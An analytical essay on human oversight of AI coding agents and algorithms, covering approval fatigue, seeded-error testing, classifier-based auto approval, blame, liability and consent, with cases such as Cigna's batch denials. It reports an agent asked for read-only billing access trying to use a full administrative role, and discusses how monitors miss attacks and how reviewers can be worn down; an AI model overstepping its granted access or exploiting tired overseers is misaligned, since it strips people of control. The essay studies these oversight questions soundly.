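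Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and says the result follows from that assumption. A reviewer who tired much more slowly would do best by seeing everything. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer catches every error, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted commands even early in their sessions. It leaves out false refusals and recovery after a break. The simulation is a good argument for measuring how attention declines, but its percentages aren't a sound basis for setting a threshold.

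Turan also found disagreement about which actions are dangerous. Three language-model personas, prompted to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, labelled the same 125 actions and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One persona called 87 actions safe and another only 45. Their disagreement partly reflects the roles that Turan assigned, and human reviewers might agree more or less. One person assigned the labels used to score the simulation, and many of the actions were chosen because they were hard to classify.

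Workload problems grow when several agents run at once. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines several failures, including oversight that becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. Anyone who wants a harmful action approved also has a reason to tire the reviewer first.

Mitchell and colleagues give a fair reason not to count on people learning how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks her to authorise steps in a plan that is already under way. Keeping track of such a plan is harder than judging search results, and the agents are changing quickly. People may still improve with practice.

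### Fitting intentions

The developer doesn't want to install malware, but she does want the checkout working by the afternoon, and saying no would delay it. Sterz and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring, where a manager has to correct a system's unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. Users of coding agents face this kind of conflict by default, because they oversee the tool whose output they need.

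Holding reviewers accountable may make them read more carefully, since they expect to justify their decisions. But Sterz and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who has to file a report every time she overrides the system may let a doubtful output stand because she can't yet explain her doubt. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but suggests that making the work more satisfying could at least make good intentions more likely.

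### Remedies

Mitchell and colleagues collect remedies from research on automation and human-computer interaction and add a few of their own. The table lists their six groups of remedies and the conditions each mainly supports.

| Group | Examples | Condition supported |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first; choosing when to see the AI's output; questions about what an approval assumes | Epistemic access, self-control |
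| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do unasked; review of whole batches; automated pre-checks | Causal power, epistemic access, self-control |
| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and refusal rates; seeded errors; audits of past decisions | None directly, but it can reveal when one fails |
| Training | Regular work without AI; practice in spotting typical errors and one's own lapses | Epistemic access, self-control |
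| Scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | Self-control |
| Role design | Reviewers with relevant expertise; separate roles; no output targets that discourage scrutiny | Fitting intentions, epistemic access |

They recommend combining several measures, and point out that breaks, rotation and seeded errors still work when a reviewer's judgment is failing, because these measures don't depend on her noticing the failure. They also admit that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance.

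**Reviewing whole plans.** One large decision can replace dozens of small ones, which saves attention, but a plan describes only what the agent intends to do. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its later actions. The checkout plan might include the step "install the payment library" but leave out `setup.py` and its contents.

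A reviewer has better access to the facts once the work is finished, but must still be able to undo it. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. The user can see which files the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted. If `setup.py` had altered her login settings, the settings file would be on that list. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files.

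In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes looked consistent with the task and stayed in the staging area for the user to accept or reject. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer interruptions. YoloFS seems to me the most promising remedy for commands like `python3 setup.py`, because it records their effects rather than relying on a guess. It doesn't cover effects outside the file system, such as a sent email, and a person still has to spot a bad change in what may be a long list.

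A reviewer who records their own answer before seeing the AI's should be harder to sway. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* with 18 final-year medical students and 30 practising physicians. Each participant classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Half saw the system's recommendation before answering, and the other half answered first and could then revise. The system's accuracy was 90 percent in the first block of ten sounds, then fell to 60, 50 and 0 percent in the next three blocks.

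Recording a view first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy equals h. It was 65 percent for participants who saw the recommendation first and 52 percent for those who first answered on their own. The unaided answers had not become significantly less accurate, so some participants must have switched from correct answers to the system's wrong ones. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that these participants doubted themselves before they doubted a system advertised as 96 percent accurate. Only six of the 48 participants reported noticing the system's decline in accuracy without being asked about changes.

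The last block also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, and real systems seldom fail so completely. Sterz and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people think about a case first did partly counter the influence of the machine's answer. An organisation could also use the recorded answers to send every disagreement to a second reader, instead of inviting the first to reconsider. The method needs adapting for permission prompts, since nobody can judge a command before seeing it. The developer could write down beforehand which files the job should access.

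A **seeded error** is a known fault that someone places among real items to see whether reviewers catch it, as Anthropic did with its planted command. Seeding errors is the most direct way to measure h. The organisation must make the fault harmless and hard to distinguish from a real request. To estimate f, it also needs to count how often reviewers refuse items it knows to be good.

The difficulty is sample size. If a reviewer refuses a share h of n seeded errors, the margin of error is roughly:

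1.96 × √(h × (1 − h) / n)

If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, the margin of error on her catch rate is 22 percentage points either way, so she could be poor or quite good. Planting more errors would narrow the range, but people find more targets when targets are common, so the test would overstate her usual catch rate. Suppose that one real command in 1,000 is dangerous, that she answers 100 prompts a day, and that the organisation plants errors at the same rate. Collecting 20 results would take 200 working days. A team of 50 would produce 1,000 results in that time, with a margin of about three points. Planted errors are therefore much better for judging an approval process than for judging a person.

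Team-level measurement would also ease two concerns that Mitchell and colleagues raise. The first is that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and managers may reuse the data to evaluate performance. The second is Goodhart's law, by which a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it. Reviewers may, for example, learn to recognise only the planted faults. Mitchell and colleagues would use a missed error to trigger a break, a rotation or retraining, which would mean almost constant breaks in a team whose members usually miss errors.

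Regulators face a similar choice. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, contrasts simple checklists, which may not work, with empirical tests, which take considerable resources. Testing is needed to find out whether people press a stop button when they should, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists.

Rotating reviewers can restore attention lost to fatigue. In Turan's model, five reviewers with a capacity of 25 actions each could share the 125 actions without tiring, and no escalated danger would get through. But if rotation had kept all of Anthropic's testers at their early-session level, they would have caught only about 17 percent of the dangerous commands instead of 13.6 percent. Rotation doesn't help when reviewers are inattentive from the start, and each new reviewer has to learn what the agent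 is doing. It also isn't an option for a developer working alone.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer not be someone who benefits from the approval. A colleague with no deadline would have less reason to approve `python3 setup.py` without checking it. But she would also know less about the task unless she had time to learn the context, and she might refuse more good requests because the delay wouldn't affect her. The case for a separate reviewer rests on incentives, and a test with seeded errors could show whether it raises h or merely makes reviewers stricter. A second person is hardly worthwhile for a routine installation, but may be for a change to a payment system.

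### Letting an automated check decide routine cases

An automated check can approve ordinary requests and leave people to review the rest. Sterz and colleagues consider this kind of preselection helpful because a reviewer with fewer cases can learn more about each one. Without it, people may also skip review entirely in practice. According to Anthropic, 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

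How much a check helps depends on what happens to the requests it flags. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 commands are dangerous and that the check flags 89 percent of them, as Anthropic's classifier did in the planted-command test. For the table, suppose also that the check flags 1 percent of safe commands and that people wrongly refuse 3 percent of the safe commands they see.

| Arrangement | Commands a person reviews | Dangerous commands that run | Safe commands refused |
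|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews everything, h = 0.136 | 100,000 | 86 | 2,997 |
| A person reviews flagged commands, h = 0.136 | 1,088 | 88 | 30 |
| A person reviews flagged commands, h = 0.5 | 1,088 | 56 | 30 |
| The check blocks flagged commands | 0 | 11 | 999 |

Sending only the flagged commands to an inattentive reviewer cuts her work by 99 percent but stops no more dangerous commands than before. She would stop more if her h rose above 0.153, which seems achievable when one in 12 of the requests she sees is dangerous instead of one in 1,000. Blocking all flagged commands stops far more dangerous ones but also refuses many that are safe.

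Claude Code's auto mode usually blocks an action that its classifier flags. The agent then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the program returns to manual approval, so people take over after repeated blocks, when careful reading matters most.

In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, automated review also had a lower rate of serious unrequested harm than manual approval (2.4 percent against 6.3 percent). Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where 7 is comparable to deleting rows from a live database. Automated review had the lower rate at every severity Anthropic tested.

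Users chose their own mode, and the comparison covers only flagged sessions from accounts that had agreed to share data. The harm rates therefore depend on how many sessions were flagged. If each mode produced 63 harmful sessions in equal use, but the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automated ones, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the modes were equally dangerous. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. The model that graded the harm could also have made different mistakes in the two groups. The figures are consistent with automated review being safer, which the planted-command test also suggests, but they can't establish how much safer it is.

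The main argument against automated review is that nobody sees the actions it wrongly allows. In a two-week trial using synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, Anthropic's classifier still missed 7 percent of the attacks after improvements. Anthropic notes that these attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, so the figure isn't an estimate for ordinary work. It is also unclear how much wrongful blocks disrupt work. About 10 percent of recent sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those blocks were correct.

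Reviewers may also lose the skill they need for the cases that remain. Mitchell and colleagues invoke the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get for the times they need to step in. This objection is serious where people now review carefully, as many radiologists do, but weaker where they approve nearly everything by reflex, since reflexive approval gives them little practice anyway.

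Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves, but someone has to decide which changes are high-stakes. The command alone may not show this, since `python3 setup.py` looks the same on a test machine as on the server that takes customers' payments.

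## Who is responsible once a person has approved?

Suppose the developer presses Yes to `python3 setup.py` on the payment server, and the script sends her customers' card details to a stranger. The log contains her name, the command and the time. She is answerable for the approval, meaning that others are entitled to an explanation from her. She is liable if the law makes her pay or punishes her. She could have prevented the theft only if she knew enough to recognise the danger and had the power to stop it.

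We can conclude from the log only that she is answerable, not that she could have stopped the theft. The prompt displayed the command but not the contents of the script, so she may have had no realistic chance of preventing the theft. Liability is separate from both questions. In many legal systems, an employer pays for harm that employees cause at work, and a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product without having been careless.

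### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this mistake its best-known name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank. The operators concluded from misleading readings that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But plant managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble and had kept the reactor running.

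Another case is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misclassified her, and Uber's system disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. Press coverage soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not Uber.

Elish doesn't deny that the operators and the driver contributed to these accidents. She argues that their share of the blame was larger than their share of the control. Her cases can't show how often this happens, because she chose famous accidents. She also includes a counterexample. In the 1980s a radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no sign of a malfunction beyond patients' reports of pain, and investigators had months to find the software error before the story became public. Elish limits her argument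 to public perceptions of blame, though she expects these to influence accident reports and the law.

An approval step makes it easier to blame the nearest person, because it puts one person's name on record before anything has gone wrong. Elish mentions a feature Tesla proposed in 2015, in which the driver would click the turn signal to "sign off" on a lane change the car had chosen. After a crash, investigators could easily find the click, but they would need far longer to establish whether the driver had had time to check the next lane.

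### Can a required reviewer excuse a flawed system?

Blame can also shift before any accident, when a government writes the rules for using an algorithm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, reviewed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise that officials must keep their discretion, and 7 require human input to be "meaningful". Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them and, more seriously, that the policies legitimise bad systems. Officials and the public accept an algorithm they would otherwise question, because they expect a person to check it. When it fails, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

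Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees a contradiction. If the score can't change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's reassurance fails. This argument is slightly too strong, since a judge could let sound scores influence her and disregard unsound ones. But she would have to be able to tell which scores are sound, and the court had no evidence that judges can.

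Green also describes how Detroit police arrested a man based on a false match from facial recognition software. The police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. With such an error rate, the detectives should have looked for other evidence, but they hadn't chosen the system.

Green's claim about people's abilities is too sweeping, since the radiologists at Northwell Health were right in nearly nine out of ten of their disagreements with an AI tool. His argument about legitimacy rests on a much weaker assumption. It applies wherever a rule permits an algorithm on condition that a person reviews its output, but nobody checks whether the review catches errors. Green doesn't establish how many agencies would have given up their algorithms without a reviewer to point to. He wants each agency to justify an algorithm in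 writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it.

Defenders of named approvers can reply that a weak reviewer is better than none. Someone who has to sign a decision has a reason to check it. The signature leaves a record for investigators, and the person affected has a decision to appeal and someone to ask about it. All three benefits can be tested against the unusually well-documented case of the American health insurer Cigna.

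### Cigna's batch denials

Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for certain tests and treatments. Software checks whether the patient's diagnosis is on a list of those for which Cigna considers the procedure necessary. If it is, Cigna pays. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, for a denial.

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches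 without opening patients' files. One said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a July 2023 press release, Cigna (2023) defended PxDx as a way to pay doctors faster. Its fuller answer, *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, states that PxDx covers about 50 low-cost procedures, that the review takes place after treatment, and that 94 percent of the claims are paid automatically. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a different diagnosis code, and most patients owe nothing extra. According to Cigna, its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match and have no incentive to deny them.

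Most of this answer is relevant to how much harm a mistaken denial does. But the 94 percent refers to claims that needed no doctor, and the dispute is about the other 6 percent. Cigna says medical directors review those claims, which flatly contradicts what its former employees say. Cigna could have argued that a signature is enough because matching codes against a published policy requires no medical judgment, but in that case the doctor would contribute only her signature.

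Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received a letter with Dopke's signature denying payment for a $350 vitamin D test. The test had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer found that it had been medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

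His appeal worked, but Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If that held for the 300,000 denials, about 285,000 went unchallenged, whether they were right or wrong. Cigna's medical directors also seem to have had little incentive to examine the cases. Each month Cigna sent them a scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had handled, and ProPublica describes no comparable count of mistaken denials.

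The record was the most useful of the three benefits. Because Cigna counted denials by doctor, reporters could work out how little time the doctors spent on them. The requirement for a doctor's review also gave patients a standard to hold the company to. California law allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Patients sued under that law and the federal law on employee benefits.

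Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that it complied because doctors make the decision (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He wrote that at 1.2 seconds per request, the doctor "allegedly cannot even provide oversight for the algorithm". At this stage a judge takes the plaintiffs' account as true, so the ruling does not establish that their account is correct. He also let a claim for breach of fiduciary duty continue because, as Courthouse News reported, Cigna's own terms require a medical director to evaluate whether care is necessary.

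Three of the six original plaintiffs could not pursue either legal claim. Cigna stated that PxDx had not handled their insurance claims, because every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and no such letters existed for these three. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. A patient's ability to challenge the process therefore depended on records that Cigna kept.

In its formal reply to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that it broke the law and that PxDx is an "algorithm". No court has yet ruled on whether the reviews were adequate. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties were still collecting evidence in August 2026, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027.

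### Legal tests of human involvement

The question that the California judge faced also arises in European law, in a more general form. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions, including explicit consent. Read literally, "solely" would let a company avoid the rule by having someone click a button to approve each decision.

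Regulators have tried to close that gap. Green recounts that a group of European data protection authorities said in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and that the UK's Information Commissioner said in 2020 that a decision remains automated if a human has just "rubberstamped" it. Both expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to overrule the system, and to weigh all the relevant information, a standard that signing 50 denials in ten seconds would almost certainly not meet.

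The same guidance suggests that decisions may count as automated if reviewers agree with the system too often. This is a poor test by itself, because an agreement rate, like an approval rate, can be the same for careful and careless reviewers. A regulator would learn much more from how often reviewers catch errors that were planted to test them.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21) on a German credit agency whose score had led a bank to refuse a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A bank employee's signature therefore doesn't necessarily take the score outside the rule. The judgment moves some responsibility from the person who signs to the company that built the score, much as Elish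 would want, but it leaves open how heavily the bank must rely on the score.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since written the regulators' test into statute. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person. The Act also relaxes the old rule by keeping tight restrictions mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. It allows other decisions if people can learn of them, comment on them, contest them and have a human intervene.

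Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers how a system is designed, not individual decisions. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also isn't in effect yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

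Neither Article 22 nor Article 14 would usually help the developer, because installing a package is not a decision about a person and a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system. Who is held responsible for the theft of the card details will depend on contracts, ordinary liability law and whatever her employer recorded.

### What an approval record must contain

Most approval logs record who approved what, and when. That is enough to identify who must explain a decision, but not to judge the explanation. In June 2026, contributors discussed this gap on a forum hosted by the European Commission, where they speak for themselves. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, Phiri (2026) asked whether an organisation could show, six months after a doctor overrode an AI recommendation, what the doctor had seen and whether she could still have intervened. Royce Priem replied that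 some of these facts exist only at the moment of decision, so a system must record them then.

The table applies these ideas to the developer's approval, with invented details.

| What to record | What it helps to establish | The developer's case |
|---|---|---|
| What the screen showed | Whether she could have recognised the danger | The command, but not the script |
| What else she could have consulted | Whether she could have found out more | The script, which called four others |
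| What she could change | Whether she had any choice besides yes or no | Nothing; she couldn't run the script in isolation |
| How long the review took, and how many items it covered | Whether she could have read the request | Two seconds, on her 300th prompt that day |
| Whether the action was still reversible | Whether a refusal would have prevented the harm | Yes, until the script ran |
| Who set these conditions | Who else has to answer | The manager who allowed installs on the payment server |

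An investigator who saw only the approver's name and the time of approval might conclude that she was careless. The fuller record would suggest that responsibility also lies, perhaps mainly, with the people who asked her to approve scripts she couldn't see.

The record has to include more than a script's name, because the script can change after someone approves it. It should hold a copy of the file or a digital fingerprint that reveals later changes. A very short review time can prove that nobody read a request, but even a long one can't show that someone did, because the reviewer may have stepped away. If a doctor signs 50 denials with one click, the log should contain one decision about 50 claims, not 50 separate reviews.

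Mototsugu Shiraki, another contributor to the forum, also proposed that reviewers record their goal and the reasons for their decision. If they do so at the time, they can't later adjust their reasons to fit the outcome. That seems reasonable for a doctor who overrides a diagnosis, but hardly for a developer who answers 100 prompts a day and would soon start pasting in the same sentence. Remy Wehrung suggested that AI agents could capture the context automatically. But as Shiraki replied, software can verify that a review took place, not supply a reason if the reviewer had none.

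### Responsibility along the whole chain

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, proposes relying less on repeated approvals and tracing responsibility through the whole sequence of events, which he calls "accountability end to end". His reason is approval fatigue, according to Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*, a Romanian news report. Amazon would have companies give each agent its own identity and narrow permissions. The log would then show that a particular agent made a change on behalf of a particular employee, instead of attributing the change to the employee alone. Investigators could find out who started the agent, what it was allowed to do and which decision led to the result. People would still approve actions where approval is really necessary, and an agent that can delete databases or transfer money would have much stricter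 limits than one that sorts documents.

Amazon has a commercial interest in customers running more agents with fewer interruptions. The proposal also only moves the approval earlier, because someone still has to decide what each agent may do. That person can take her time and consider the whole job, so she is better placed than someone answering her three-hundredth prompt. But she has to foresee what the agent might do with its permissions, and her mistakes affect every later action.

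The Cigna case shows how much an investigator can miss by looking only at who signed a decision. In 2014, Cigna officials considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. They estimated that Cigna would turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, and save about $2.4 million. Their presentation acknowledged that the denials would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. The outcome of a claim for that test then depended mostly on the list, so the people who wrote and approved the list had far more power to prevent wrongful denials than the doctors whose names went on the letters.

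Tracing the chain can produce the opposite difficulty, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. If an executive proposed the list, lawyers cleared it, engineers built it and doctors signed the results, each can blame the others. A log can list everyone involved, but someone still has to decide how to divide the blame. An organisation can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who is accountable for the whole system and giving that person the authority to change or stop it. At Cigna that would be someone who could take a test off the list, and at the web shop someone who could bar agents from the payment server.

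## When does an approval, or the lack of an objection, amount to consent?

The log on the payment server proves that the developer pressed Yes, but not that she consented to what `python3 setup.py` did. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished two senses of informed consent in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their 1986 book on medical ethics. In the first sense, a patient consents when she autonomously authorises a treatment, which means that she substantially understands it, nobody else controls her decision, and she intends to give the doctor permission. In the second, informed consent is whatever satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form, which a patient can give without autonomously authorising the treatment.

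Authorising a procedure and giving legally valid consent to it can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a 19-year-old who decides after long thought to give a kidney to her injured twin. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect in a state where patients must be 21 to agree to surgery. They also cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form was valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient didn't. Under the same statute, consent was valid even if nobody had told the patient anything, as long as a reasonable person would have agreed.

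Authorising is also more than going along with a proposal. A person has to use her own authority to give someone else the right to act, and accept some responsibility for what follows. Faden and Beauchamp compare a patient who submits to a doctor's orders with a child who submits to a spanking from the school principal, since neither has given permission. A developer who presses Yes because the prompt is in her way may be closer to submitting than to authorising.

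Faden and Beauchamp judge consent rules by how well they track autonomous authorisation. Other things being equal, better rules produce more genuine authorisations, reject fewer of them and accept fewer approvals that aren't genuine authorisations. An approval prompt that people answer by reflex accepts nearly all the approvals that aren't genuine.

### The usual conditions

Writers on medical consent usually require disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and the act of consenting itself. A consent also has a scope, and people can normally withdraw it. The developer's approval of `python3 setup.py` meets some of these conditions better than others:

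- Information: She saw the command but not the contents of the script. Disclosure matters only as a means to knowledge, since a doctor who becomes a patient may need no explanation.
- Understanding: She would have to grasp that an install script can do anything her account can do.
- Voluntariness: A deadline made refusing unpleasant, but she could still refuse. An order from her manager to accept every prompt would be different. The law firm White & Case advises employers to consider whether employees' consent to data processing is really freely given.
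- Competence: Faden and Beauchamp treat this as the ability to perform a particular task. She may be competent to judge a Python package and not a change to network security.
- Scope: People can authorise broadly, within general guidelines, or narrowly, for one procedure. Her Yes covered one command, which she took to be an installation.
- Withdrawal: She can forbid further installs, but she can't recall card details that have left the server.

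So she permitted the script to run, but she didn't authorise the theft. If she knew that install scripts can contain anything, she accepted a risk, but that didn't give anyone permission to steal from her, just as leaving a bicycle unlocked doesn't give anyone permission to take it.

The developer also could not have consented on her customers' behalf. Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, defines consent as giving someone a special right to act in an area where normally only the person consenting is free to act. By this definition, she can consent to an agent using her own files but not her customers' card details, even if she reads the prompt carefully.

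### Can silence count?

Agents do many things without asking, and a user who says nothing may seem to have agreed. Philosophers have long argued about a similar inference in politics. John Locke held in the seventeenth century that governments need the consent of the people they govern, but few people have ever expressly given it. He argued that anyone who has "any possession, or enjoyment" of a government's territory, whether by owning land there or only by travelling on the highway, tacitly consents to its laws.

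Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, replied that a man can consent in this way only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice, and that most people believe they owe obedience by birth. A peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages can also hardly leave. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who doesn't consent to the captain's rule by staying on board, since he would drown if he left. Hume thought the truest case of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its government and laws.

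Simmons also rejects Locke's argument, but he thinks silence can sometimes count as consent. If a chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks for objections, members who hear him and stay silent have consented. Simmons gives five conditions for reading silence this way. The table applies them to two ways an agent might announce the deletion of an old test database. It could mention the deletion in a log that scrolls past as it works, or it could post a notice at two o'clock that it will delete the database at three unless the developer presses Stop.

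| Simmons's condition | Entry in a scrolling log | Notice an hour ahead |
|---|---|---|
| She knows that her consent is at issue | No; it looks like a progress report | Yes, if she reads the notice |
| She has a reasonable period to object, and knows how | No | An hour, and a Stop button |
| She knows when the period ends | No | Three o'clock |
| Objecting is reasonably easy | Only if she is watching | One click |
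| Objecting wouldn't cost her dearly | Usually | Usually; the job takes a little longer |

Her silence about the log entry isn't evidence of consent, because she may have been looking at another window. The notice is more like the board meeting, but the chairman can see who is awake and the agent can't. The agent could ask her to confirm that she has read the notice, but it could just as easily ask her about the database directly. Her silence after three o'clock doesn't authorize the action either, because permission has to come first. At most, it suggests that she can accept the result.

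Simmons distinguishes signs of consent from acts that only "imply" consent. An act can imply consent by showing that someone would have agreed if asked, or because it would be pointless unless she were prepared to agree. It can also bind her as if she had agreed, as joining a baseball game may bind a player to accept the umpire's decisions. Simmons thinks Locke confused this last kind of act with consent.

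Agents constantly rely on permission implied by instructions that would be pointless without it. A developer who tells an agent to publish the new checkout tonight is committed to letting it build the checkout first. But an instruction implies permission only for what the job needs. Anthropic describes an internal case in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. A classifier stopped it because the role went far beyond the request.

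### The data-protection test

European data-protection law is stricter than Simmons about silence. Article 4(11) of the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and expressed through a statement or another clear affirmative action. All of these elements must be present, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing explains in *Consent (Article 4(11) GDPR)*. Recital 32, an explanatory passage reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 32 UK GDPR*, gives ticking a box and "choosing technical settings" as possible ways to consent, and rules out silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity. According to the rest of the recital, in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, someone who wants data for several purposes needs consent for all of them, and an electronic request must be clear, concise and no more disruptive than necessary.

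Article 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (the GDPR) requires whoever relies on consent to prove that it was given. A written request for consent must be separate from other matters, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A court must also take into account whether a company offered a service only to people who consented to data use that the service didn't need.

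The leading case on whether inactivity counts as consent concerns Planet49, a German company that ran promotional games online. Its sign-up page had a pre-ticked box for agreeing to advertising cookies. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent (*Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent*, 2019). According to HSF Kramer's *Cookie consent clarity active consent is required* (2019), the court reasoned that nobody could establish objectively whether a player who left the tick in place had agreed, because the player might have ignored the message.

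The court's rule differs from Simmons's view mostly over evidence. Some of Planet49's players probably did read the box and were happy to leave it ticked. The rule rejects their genuine consent in order to exclude players who didn't really consent. This does little harm, since a willing player can tick the box herself. But a player can also click Accept without reading, so requiring an action isn't enough. Consent must also be informed and specific, and a click is poor evidence that it is either.

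The GDPR's test applies to the use of personal data, and the court extended it to the storage of cookies. It doesn't determine whether an agent may install a package or delete a test database that contains no personal data. Those questions depend on contracts, company policy and other law. Consent is also only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, so the lack of valid consent doesn't by itself make a use illegal. For example, a web shop doesn't need a customer's consent to use her address for a delivery she has ordered.

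### What people mistake for consent

Clicking Yes out of habit is an affirmative action, but a user who would have clicked Yes whatever the prompt displayed hasn't made a decision about the command she approved. Even an attentive click authorises little if the prompt contains little information about the command.

Users don't have to do anything to accept a default setting. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode, where the classifier replaces most prompts. Users who had already chosen another default may be asked once whether to switch, and anyone can change modes with a keyboard shortcut. Someone who never changes the setting hasn't consented to the classifier, just as Planet49's players hadn't consented to cookies. But she hadn't consented to the old prompts either, because they were also a default, and a program has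 to start in some mode. Anthropic therefore has to justify the change by its safety and convenience, and give users who disagree an easy way to opt out.

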